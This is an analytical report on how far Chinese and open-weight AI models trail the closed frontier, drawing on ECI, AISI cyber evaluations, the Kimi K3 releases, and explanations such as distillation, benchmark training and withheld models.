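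Between 2023 and the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of the ECI was American, and Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. That is twice the average lag for open-weight models over nearly the same years, even though almost all the leading Chinese models were open-weight. Part of the difference is real, because an American model, Llama 3.1, briefly closed the open-weight gap. Much of the rest probably comes from Epoch AI's use of different rules to decide when a model has caught up. When it compares countries, it treats two models as equal only if their scores are within one ECI point. When it compares open-weight and closed models, it accepts any difference that is not statistically significant, which can be several points and amounted to two months in 2026. The published averages therefore do not show that China is much further behind than open-weight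 developers are.

The average also hides how the lag rose and fell. The longest lag, 14 months, dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and no Chinese model had passed it by the end of that year, so the lag had risen back to about eight months by mid-December. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 then passed o3 in January 2026. A journalist could therefore have used the same series to report a widening gap in December and a narrowing one in February.

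CAISI's two estimates in 2026, eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and about six for GLM-5.2, suggest some narrowing, although CAISI changed its set of tests in between. PortBench, a held-out software test that Z.ai could not have trained for, does not show this narrowing. The best open-weight model in June, GLM-5.2, did no better on it than the best in April, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scoring 42% against 44%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both released that spring, but even the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60% on PortBench.

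### Cyber capabilities

The clearest evidence of a narrowing gap since 2025 comes from AISI's July 2026 study of cyber capabilities, which used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a single skill. AISI took them from a suite of 96 to compare new models with those it tested in earlier years. It grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone technical with little security background, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

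The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model had to work through a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times and recorded how far it got.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On the simulated network it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. AISI's range of four to seven months comes from these two comparisons.

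DeepSeek V4 Pro did less well. AISI judged it comparable on the short tasks to Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. Jack Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 465*, placed it between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would allow a lag of more than eight months. On the network it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even at release. The four-to-seven-month range therefore describes the best open-weight model available, and the next best was further behind.

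The earlier figure of six to ten months comes from AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The narrowing is best supported for the short tasks, where the lag fell to four or five months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. thezvi adds that the short tasks are becoming too easy to separate the best models, and that open-weight models are at their strongest on tasks like these. If so, the narrowing is partly a result of the test. However, AISI's set-up slightly overstated the lag, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models.

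The followers were cheaper to use. For tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated an average cost of $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2 at the developers' advertised prices.

AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that closed ones had just made. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, had brought some of the largest gains in cyber capability since AISI began testing. Kimi K3 provided an early check. In a joint preliminary assessment, published on 23 July and updated in August, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well below the most recent leaders but above GLM-5.2:

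| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | not averaged |
| ExploitBench, tasks with the most severe outcome (of 41) | not given | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 also completed the whole network in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The institutes did not convert these results into months. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives Mythos Preview 57% on ExploitBench, so Kimi K3 had not reached the level of a model launched 100 days before it. The results therefore suggest a cyber lag of at least 100 days, and it could be much longer. The overall estimate for Kimi K3 is also unusually uncertain because it depends on ExploitBench alone.

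In October, Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models on the cyber version of the ECI. It found that the best open-weight model, by then Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. That lag is longer than AISI's figure for short tasks and close to its figure for the simulated network. The two organisations use different tests, so the lag may not have grown between July and October, but the October result is not evidence that it kept shrinking.

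### The Kimi K3 episode

Kimi K3 became the most widely discussed case of a Chinese company catching up since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model to date. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Claude Fable 5 until early 2027. Google's shares fell 4.4% on the day of the announcement and Nvidia's fell more than 2%, according to thezvi.

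Some commentators concluded that China had caught up with the United States. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) opened with "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." It relied on the Arena, where Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a web page that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled *China has caught up in frontier AI*. He argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, as quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

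Others saw a smaller change. Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, thought the gap had fallen to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed six to nine. He called this the closest open models had come to the frontier since R1. thezvi's best guess was six months. He thought Moonshot was further behind in the main training run and closer in the refinements made afterward, partly because of distillation. He cited researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the main run was about eight months behind.

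The estimates from scaling01 were 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI and 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where the fitted lines gave 2.9 months. The trend also differs between the two indexes. On Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01 found that the Chinese laboratories had been improving faster than the American ones since some time between August and October 2025, but the fitted lines on the ECI showed no sign of convergence between the two countries.

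The best estimate of the gap in general capability seems to be four to six months. Lambert's range overlaps with scaling01's on the ECI, and thezvi's guess is only slightly higher. China had caught up in a few skills. Kimi K3 led at building web pages and matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, it still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro, and it was far behind in the cyber tests. Moonshot conceded in its announcement that the model trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

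Kimi K3 may not have narrowed the gap at all. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, was about five months behind on the ECI when it came out in April, so K3 roughly returned the gap to that size. thezvi also notes that K3's preliminary score was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. He attributes the excitement to the timing of releases, because the lag grows for months and then shrinks in a day when a new model comes out. By his count, ten releases and other events between R1 and Kimi K3 could have set off the same reaction.

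However, Kimi K3 was further ahead of trend on Artificial Analysis's index, where its lag was about half the lag given by the fitted lines. People who mainly care about the everyday coding and office work that this index emphasises had more reason to be surprised.

### After GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro

scaling01 suspected in July that Kimi K3 looked close only because American companies were holding back their best work. Once Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, the argument went, nobody would talk of catching up. Both companies had released those models by October, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of Kimi K3 that had undergone much more training after the main run.

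*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Moonshot's new model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which each scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Willison noted that no open-weight model had ever done so well against the frontier, although Moonshot had not yet published the weights. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the best open-weight model in the world.

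This result counts against scaling01's prediction, but scaling01 considers the index a poor measure of general capability. The index score also doesn't account for how much text a model produces to reach its answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model produced 150 million tokens on the tests, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) provides the most recent count. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days between the release of its weights and the first day a public closed model had matched or exceeded its score. He took the scores from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, because the tests in its Intelligence Index change from version to version.

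| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro has the shortest lag of the five, but Llama 3.1 was only a week further behind more than two years earlier. By these figures, the lag has shortened since R1 but is almost as long as it was in the summer of 2024. The result also depends heavily on whose open-weight models are compared. The best American one, Ergo, matched Claude Fable 5 from June and was about three months behind its Chinese rival.

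Raschka's starting date suits the question of when anyone can download a capability, but the date customers could first use a model is more relevant to competition between companies. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October, 12 days before it released the weights, so by that measure the model was 52 days behind Fable 5.1.

The lag then grew again. By 3 December, Moonshot had not released a better model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) treats those 93 days as the time the model took to catch up, but 29 of them came after the release of its weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points on the Progress Index, compared with 368 for the new leader, Claude Fable 5.2.

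The score gap on the Intelligence Index widened more sharply. In late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader. By 4 December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, EconoTimes reported. A revision of the index could explain some of the increase, but new American models restored much of the lead within six weeks.

Moonshot announced that it had deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If evaluators later find that the model's cyber capabilities trail those of the closed models by more than Kimi K3's did, the longer lag may reflect this decision and give little indication of what Moonshot can build.

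## Why following systems catch up

Since mid-2025 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have stayed about three to eight months behind the closed frontier, although their developers have far less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined.

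Following systems may catch up because extra compute yields less and less improvement, because training is getting cheaper for everyone, or because followers are learning from the leaders' own models. Each of these would narrow the real gap in capability. Some of the catching up may be only apparent, however, if followers are training for the tests or leaders are holding back their best models.

### Diminishing returns to compute

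A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss measures how badly it does this. The model gives some probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −log p over many tokens. More compute lowers the loss, but by less each time. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will eventually bring "meek" models, those with small budgets, close to the best ones. They use a formula that other researchers fitted to earlier training runs:

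L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the training compute in operations. The first term is the part of the loss that compute can reduce, and 1.7 is the part that remains however much compute is used. Ten times as much compute multiplies the first term by 10^(−0.155), or about 0.70. Going from 10^20 to 10^21 operations therefore lowers the loss by 0.26, while going from 10^24 to 10^25 lowers it by only 0.06. A developer's tenfold compute advantage thus reduces the loss by about a quarter as much at the larger scale.

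The paper then compares two developers over time. The small one spends $1,000 on a training run every year, which initially buys 10^20 operations. The large one starts with the same budget and multiplies it by 3.57 each year. For both, hardware becomes 1.4 times as cost-effective each year, and algorithms need 2.8 times less compute for the same result. If better algorithms are counted as extra compute, the small developer's "effective compute" grows about fourfold a year and the large one's about fourteenfold. The table shows the figures for both.

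| Year | Large developer's budget | Loss, small developer | Loss, large developer | Gap in loss | Small developer's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |

The gap in loss grows at first and then shrinks. Writing g_h, g_a and g_i for the yearly growth in hardware, algorithms and investment, and α for the exponent 0.155, it peaks after

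t = ln[ln(g_h g_a g_i) / ln(g_h g_a)] / (α ln g_i)

which comes to 3.3 years. After that, the progress that both developers share does more for the small one than the growing budget does for the large one. An older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, delays the peak to about ten years. By year ten in the table, the large developer is spending 340,000 times as much for an advantage of 0.09.

Diminishing returns shrink the score gap, at least if the score is loss, but the lag in the last column grows. After ten years, the small developer's model is as good as the large developer's was shortly after year five. If the small developer always had a tenth of the large developer's budget, its lag would stay at about ten and a half months. Diminishing returns therefore cannot explain a lag that gets shorter. They also never let the small developer overtake the large one, because the small developer's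 loss is always higher.

Gundlach and colleagues have better evidence for a related claim about people who only want to run a model. The price of running a model of a given quality has fallen at least ninefold a year, so someone with a fixed budget can soon run a model close to the best. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many subjects, models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens have come much closer to the best models at any price. For training budgets, Gundlach and colleagues had to use the number of parameters as a rough stand-in for compute. In those data, which they call inconclusive, the gap looks constant or even growing.

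The theory also assumes that both developers are training models to predict the same fixed body of human text. That described most training fairly well until 2024. Much of the recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A rich developer can spend its money on teaching its models new skills instead of making them slightly better at predicting the same text. The paper says it is uncertain whether the theory holds for such training.

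The other weak point is using loss as a stand-in for capability. A curve fitted between loss and scores on MMLU, an easier relative of MMLU-Pro, partly addresses this. The gap in scores also opens and then closes, but it stays open longer when a task requires several correct answers in a row, because a model's chance of completing p steps is its success rate on one step raised to the power p. Over 100 steps, a model that gets 99% of steps right succeeds 37% of the time, while one that gets 98% right succeeds 13% of the time.

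Average loss can also hide the lack of a skill that few tokens depend on. Tokens that depend on arithmetic are rare, so being unable to add raises a model's average loss only slightly. And in a contest, a slightly better competitor may win nearly every time. Long software projects have many steps and hacking is a contest, so the argument that meek models converge is weakest for some of the capabilities that worry people most.

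### Cheaper training and copied ideas

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) examine the falling cost of training without assuming any particular curve. They write a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money invested, f_h converts money into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training a program to classify ImageNet images with 93% accuracy from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

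Improving efficiency has two effects. The first, called the access effect, is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The second, the performance effect, is that a given budget buys more performance, which helps the leader too. Suppose a large company, a smaller one and a private individual each keep their budget constant. As efficiency improves, the large company reaches a new capability first, the smaller company later and the individual last. By then, the large company has moved on to more advanced capabilities.

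On this account, cheaper training spreads old capabilities but gives followers no way to overtake the leader. Pilz and colleagues expect the lead, if anything, to grow, because leaders have also been raising their budgets. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. OpenAI published the architecture and training methods of GPT-2 but almost nothing similar for GPT-4, so newer improvements spread less easily. The exception is tasks with a performance ceiling, where followers catch up once the leader can't improve any further. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s.

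The two papers disagree less than they seem to. In both, the leader stays ahead while its earlier achievements become cheap to reproduce. Gundlach and colleagues add that the remaining lead will eventually stop mattering much, which implies that performance has a ceiling and that leaders are approaching it. This is plausible for predicting human text, but much less so for software engineering or mathematics, where leaders are still gaining abilities that no system had a year earlier.

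To make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, then, a follower needs savings that the leader does not also get. Epoch AI considers how a follower might get them by inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, or using the leader's models. Only inventing better methods could take the follower past the frontier, although copying would leave it more money for inventing.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies are unusually inventive. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, quotes the analyst Brendan Burke, who credits Chinese companies with cutting the computation needed for attention by an order of magnitude. Attention is the step in which a model relates each piece of text to the others, and it takes a lot of computation in long documents. Burke thinks the shortage of chips forced Chinese companies to look for savings in computation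 that American companies did not need. According to Interconnects, Moonshot reports an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3.

But Moonshot's 2.5-fold improvement is over its own earlier model, and Gundlach and colleagues treat a 2.8-fold gain as a normal year's progress for the whole field. Epoch AI doubts that companies with little compute innovate faster. Testing new ideas takes compute, and AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. The leaders can also hire almost anyone. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. The transformer (the design behind current language models), scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

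Copying can be quick even when the leader publishes little. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a rival, RoseTTAFold, in about seven months. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on a measure on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with about a tenth of o1's compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative. These followers benefited partly from knowing that such systems could be built. They could also skip the leader's failed experiments, and Interconnects suggests this may be a large part of why Chinese companies seem to get so much from their money.

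Copying takes time, however. A company that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader keeps working during those months. Followers also have to find out which details matter, and MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. Leaders copy public methods too, and a company with ten times the compute can use them at ten times the scale. Interconnects traces one efficient form of attention from academic work in late 2024 to Kimi K3, and related designs have appeared in models from Alibaba and the American chip company Nvidia.

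Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, but does not rule it out. Compute alone is clearly not enough. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *Podcast #21*, estimate that Chinese open-weight models usually lag by four to six months and American ones by eight to nine, even though American companies can freely buy the best chips. In remarks on the same podcast feed, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis pointed out that Google DeepMind, Meta and the makers of Grok have each at times fallen behind the best Chinese models while spending more. Patel rates Moonshot's staff about as highly as those of the leading American laboratories and thinks it mainly lacks compute. The quality of a follower's researchers may therefore determine how close it gets to the leaders, though good researchers have not yet been enough to put a follower ahead.

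### Distillation

The most disputed explanation is that followers distil the leaders' models, meaning that they train their own models on the leaders' outputs. When those outputs include reasoning as well as answers, a follower's model can learn in days a way of solving problems that the leader's model acquired through long and expensive trial and error.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) provides the clearest demonstration. DeepSeek's researchers had their R1 model generate 800,000 examples, then fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on them without reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the fine-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen family. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, MATH is an easier set of competition problems, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

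| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student with 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
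| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The last two rows are for comparison. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no examples from R1, and it scored 26 points below the distilled student on AIME. For a small model, distillation from a good teacher took less compute and gave better results than reinforcement learning alone. Smaller students benefit less from distillation, and the benefit also depends on the subject. The 7-billion-parameter student solved six times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did no better on the science questions, which require more factual knowledge.

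Small differences in the table mean little. When *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reran the 32-billion-parameter student on the same AIME problems, the student's score varied between 60% and 80%. The gains are also narrower than these four tests suggest. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that distillation from R1 improved Llama models' logical reasoning by about 20% but their overall performance by less than 3%. Several of the models it covers got worse at understanding or writing text.

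Small models commonly seem to do much worse on math problems that are embedded in a context, however the models learned. In *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026), a distilled Llama model's score on AIME problems fell from 43% to 11% when the researchers embedded the problems this way. That result offers some support for the idea that distilled models learn only the surface of what the teacher does, but the score of a Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning also fell, from 33% to 3%.

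Epoch AI tried to use such results to estimate how much compute distillation saves. On GPQA, the models distilled from R1 matched ordinary models that used several times as much compute, and on MATH they matched models that used at least a hundred times as much. Each figure comes from a single benchmark, so Epoch AI also looked for models that kept a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open American model whose training included distillation, outperformed its closest rivals with a sixth of the data. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet voters preferred the larger model only 56% of the time. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of several, though probably less than ten.

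A saving of that size would explain much of the measured lag. At the growth rates in Gundlach and colleagues' model, a constant tenfold disadvantage puts a follower ten and a half months behind. If distillation cuts that disadvantage to a third, the lag falls to about five and a half months, which is close to what Epoch AI and others have measured. This is a rough calculation using growth rates that predate reasoning models, and a different saving of the same size would fit the measurements equally well.

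American companies and officials have made much stronger claims. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic says the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Just Security reported that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month, and that Google documented attempts to extract the capabilities of its Gemini models.

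The White House repeated the accusation in April. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named the three companies Anthropic had accused and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. Their advisory called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. China's foreign ministry called the charge groundless, according to Osmonbekov.

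Anthropic seems to have good evidence that the exchanges took place. It traced some of the accounts to named researchers and watched MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. But the number of exchanges does not show how much the companies' models improved. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it competes with these companies and supports the export controls that their success calls into question.

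Nathan Lambert, who has worked on Olmo and writes Interconnects, is the best-known sceptic. In February, in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as too few to matter for a model of that size. He took the other two companies' use more seriously, estimating it at 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model noticeably in the stages after its main training run. But he did not think it was a crucial factor, because the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning. In that stage, a model has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's answers cannot replace them.

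Lambert adds in *How distillation is used today* that copied answers mostly help a model get started in an unfamiliar subject, and that much more work follows. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and researchers who build open training sets have had trouble replacing their old teachers with newer, better models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and treats copied examples as a convenience. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, without any starting examples of reasoning, and it solved 77.9% of the AIME problems, compared with 79.8% for R1. The author also points out that American companies pay human experts billions of dollars for worked solutions. Chinese companies could do the same, but they copy from models because it is cheaper.

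This rebuts the claim that Chinese progress would stop without American models, but it is less convincing evidence that distillation hardly matters. R1-Zero was a very large model, and DeepSeek's smaller models gained little from reinforcement learning alone. Anthropic also found that the companies used Claude to grade answers and generate tasks, which directly supports reinforcement learning. Lambert replies that the amounts were small and that grading by another model works poorly.

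Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came too late to have had any effect, since Anthropic released it only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. MiniMax's quick switch to a new target shows that a company can start collecting answers from a new model at once, but Moonshot would also have had to train on them and finish the later stages in about five weeks. It is more likely that Moonshot used the outputs of older Claude models.

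The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* found support for the accusation in Kimi K3's uneven results. The model was good at ordinary programming but weak at cyber attacks, as a model that had learned from Claude's answers would be, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. A later Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, makes this evidence less persuasive. By the end of October, Lambert judged in an essay on Lambert and Brand's podcast feed that GLM-5.3 had reached the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview. The same filters should have stopped Z.ai from copying those skills, so it presumably developed most of them itself.

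Every student in DeepSeek's table scored below its teacher, and copying alone will normally leave a follower behind. A student can pass its teacher if its developer adds something beyond copying. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists a model from the company Skywork that began as the 7-billion-parameter student. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME score from 55.5% to 69.8%, level with the student twice its size. Interconnects reports that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it so well. A follower could overtake the leader in this way, but the last part of the gain would have to come from its own training.

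Copying also goes both ways. The American company Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the later training of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. The best evidence on how much distillation matters would come from stopping it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that this would cause a temporary setback, mostly for the smaller independent companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both published new defences in the autumn of 2026. If these defences work and Chinese models in 2027 are no further behind, distillation was not keeping the gap narrow.

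### Training towards public benchmarks

A developer can also raise its scores by training its model on tasks that resemble the tests. Reinforcement learning uses environments, which are sets of tasks with an automatic check on the result. If an environment closely resembles a public benchmark, training on it will improve the model's score more than its ability to do other work. Lambert expects Chinese companies to keep up on any part of the Artificial Analysis index for which somebody can build a matching environment. They don't always have to build it themselves, because the leading American laboratories pay very large sums for new environments and the sellers later offer them to followers at a steep discount.

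The evidence for this is mostly indirect. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro much further behind on held-out tests than on the ones DeepSeek chose. Since about autumn 2025, Chinese companies have also been gaining on American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, but not on the ECI, which covers a wider range of tests. scaling01 suggests that the Artificial Analysis tests are well known and easy to practise for, but also offers other explanations, including distillation and luck, and notes that looking only at the two fastest-improving Chinese companies will naturally show fast progress. Lambert adds that Chinese companies have a motive, because they benefit from appearing to be right behind the leaders. When he uses their models, he finds that they perform worse on long documents and that he has to restart them more often.

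American companies train towards benchmarks too, so this training affects the gap only to the extent that the two groups differ in it. Practice can also teach a real skill. DeepSeek tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, whose problems appeared after R1 was trained. R1 solved 75% of them and o1 solved 80%, whereas both had solved 79–80% of the 2024 problems. The gap on the new test was less than one problem out of 15. The co-founder of Larridin, a measurement firm that tracks companies' software work, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75% of those companies' engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the price. Epoch AI also used GLM-5.3 to build a working web page that could steal files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in the Firefox browser, a task that takes more than test practice.

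Benchmark training can put a follower ahead on a particular index, as may have happened when Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored GPT-6 Astra in October. The lead lasts only as long as the index keeps testing the same things. Lambert expects the next tests to involve accounting, law and health care, where much of the useful data is private. Accountants don't publish their clients' books online, as programmers have done with enormous amounts of code. Followers will find those tests harder to prepare for, so the measured gap may widen even if the real one does not.

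### Models held back

If a leading company keeps its best model to itself for several months, the public frontier stands still while followers move closer to it. scaling01 explained Kimi K3's apparent success this way, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were unsure of the law on releasing systems that might help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how large the effect can be. Anthropic's staff had a version of it in late February 2026, but the general public got no model of similar strength until Fable 5 on 9 June. The two are within about a point of each other on the ECI, by scaling01's estimate. If the February version was as good as the one Anthropic announced, someone who counted only public releases would date that level of capability three and a half months later than Anthropic's staff would. That difference is more than half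 the usual estimate of the Chinese lag.

Followers also have unreleased models, so the difference between leaders' and followers' release delays is what distorts the gap. scaling01 believes that American companies test for safety much more thoroughly, which could add about a month to their delay. But a constant difference would make the gap look too small every year, not make it appear to shrink. Withholding can explain a narrowing trend only if leaders have been waiting longer than they used to. The Mythos delay suggests that they did in the first half of 2026, but one case is weak evidence, and no company publishes when its models were ready.

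When a company withholds a model, followers get no closer to the true frontier, and the frontier may move further away from them. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot use, and the company can meanwhile use it to generate training data and speed up its own research. Epoch AI thought in April that such gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected them to grow within a few years. If they do grow, the gap between public models could keep narrowing while the leaders' unreleased models get further ahead.

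## How forecasters extend capability trends

Most people predict whether followers will close the remaining gap by extending a trend. They plot past scores against release dates, fit a curve and extend it into the future. Choosing the curve is harder than fitting it, because several curves can fit the same history about equally well but give different predictions for next year.

### Lines, breaks and curves

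In the simplest method, a forecaster keeps only the models that scored higher than every earlier model, which excludes most of the data, and fits a straight line to their scores by least squares. This method chooses the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. The line's slope is the yearly rate of progress.

In the ECI scores that Epoch AI published for models up to December 2025, thirteen models set a record between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Suppose three forecasters use these records to predict the top score on 23 April 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

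| Record-setters used | Slope, points a year | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first five, up to May 2024 | 3.1 | 135.0 | 24.4 too low |
| All thirteen | 12.7 | 157.7 | 1.7 too low |
| The last eight, from o1-mini onward | 13.5 | 159.4 | none |

The exact match in the last row is luck, given the uncertainty in every score and Epoch AI's later revisions. The forecast in the first row missed by 24 points because reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and there was no sign of them in the first five data points.

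The early slope is also based on very little data. Adding one older model, GPT-3.5 from March 2022, raises it from 3.1 to 4.5 points a year, which reduces the apparent later speed-up from fourfold to threefold.

Forecasters who suspect that progress is speeding up can fit several other curves. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is time, and the other letters are parameters fitted to the data.

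| Curve | Formula | Assumption about the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | It never changes |
| Two separate lines | One a and b for reasoning models, another for the rest | It jumps and then continues at a new rate |
| Line with a break | A slope that changes at one date | It changes once |
| Exponential | y = a + b × e^(ct) | It grows by a fixed percentage a year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | It grows without limit as t approaches t₀ |

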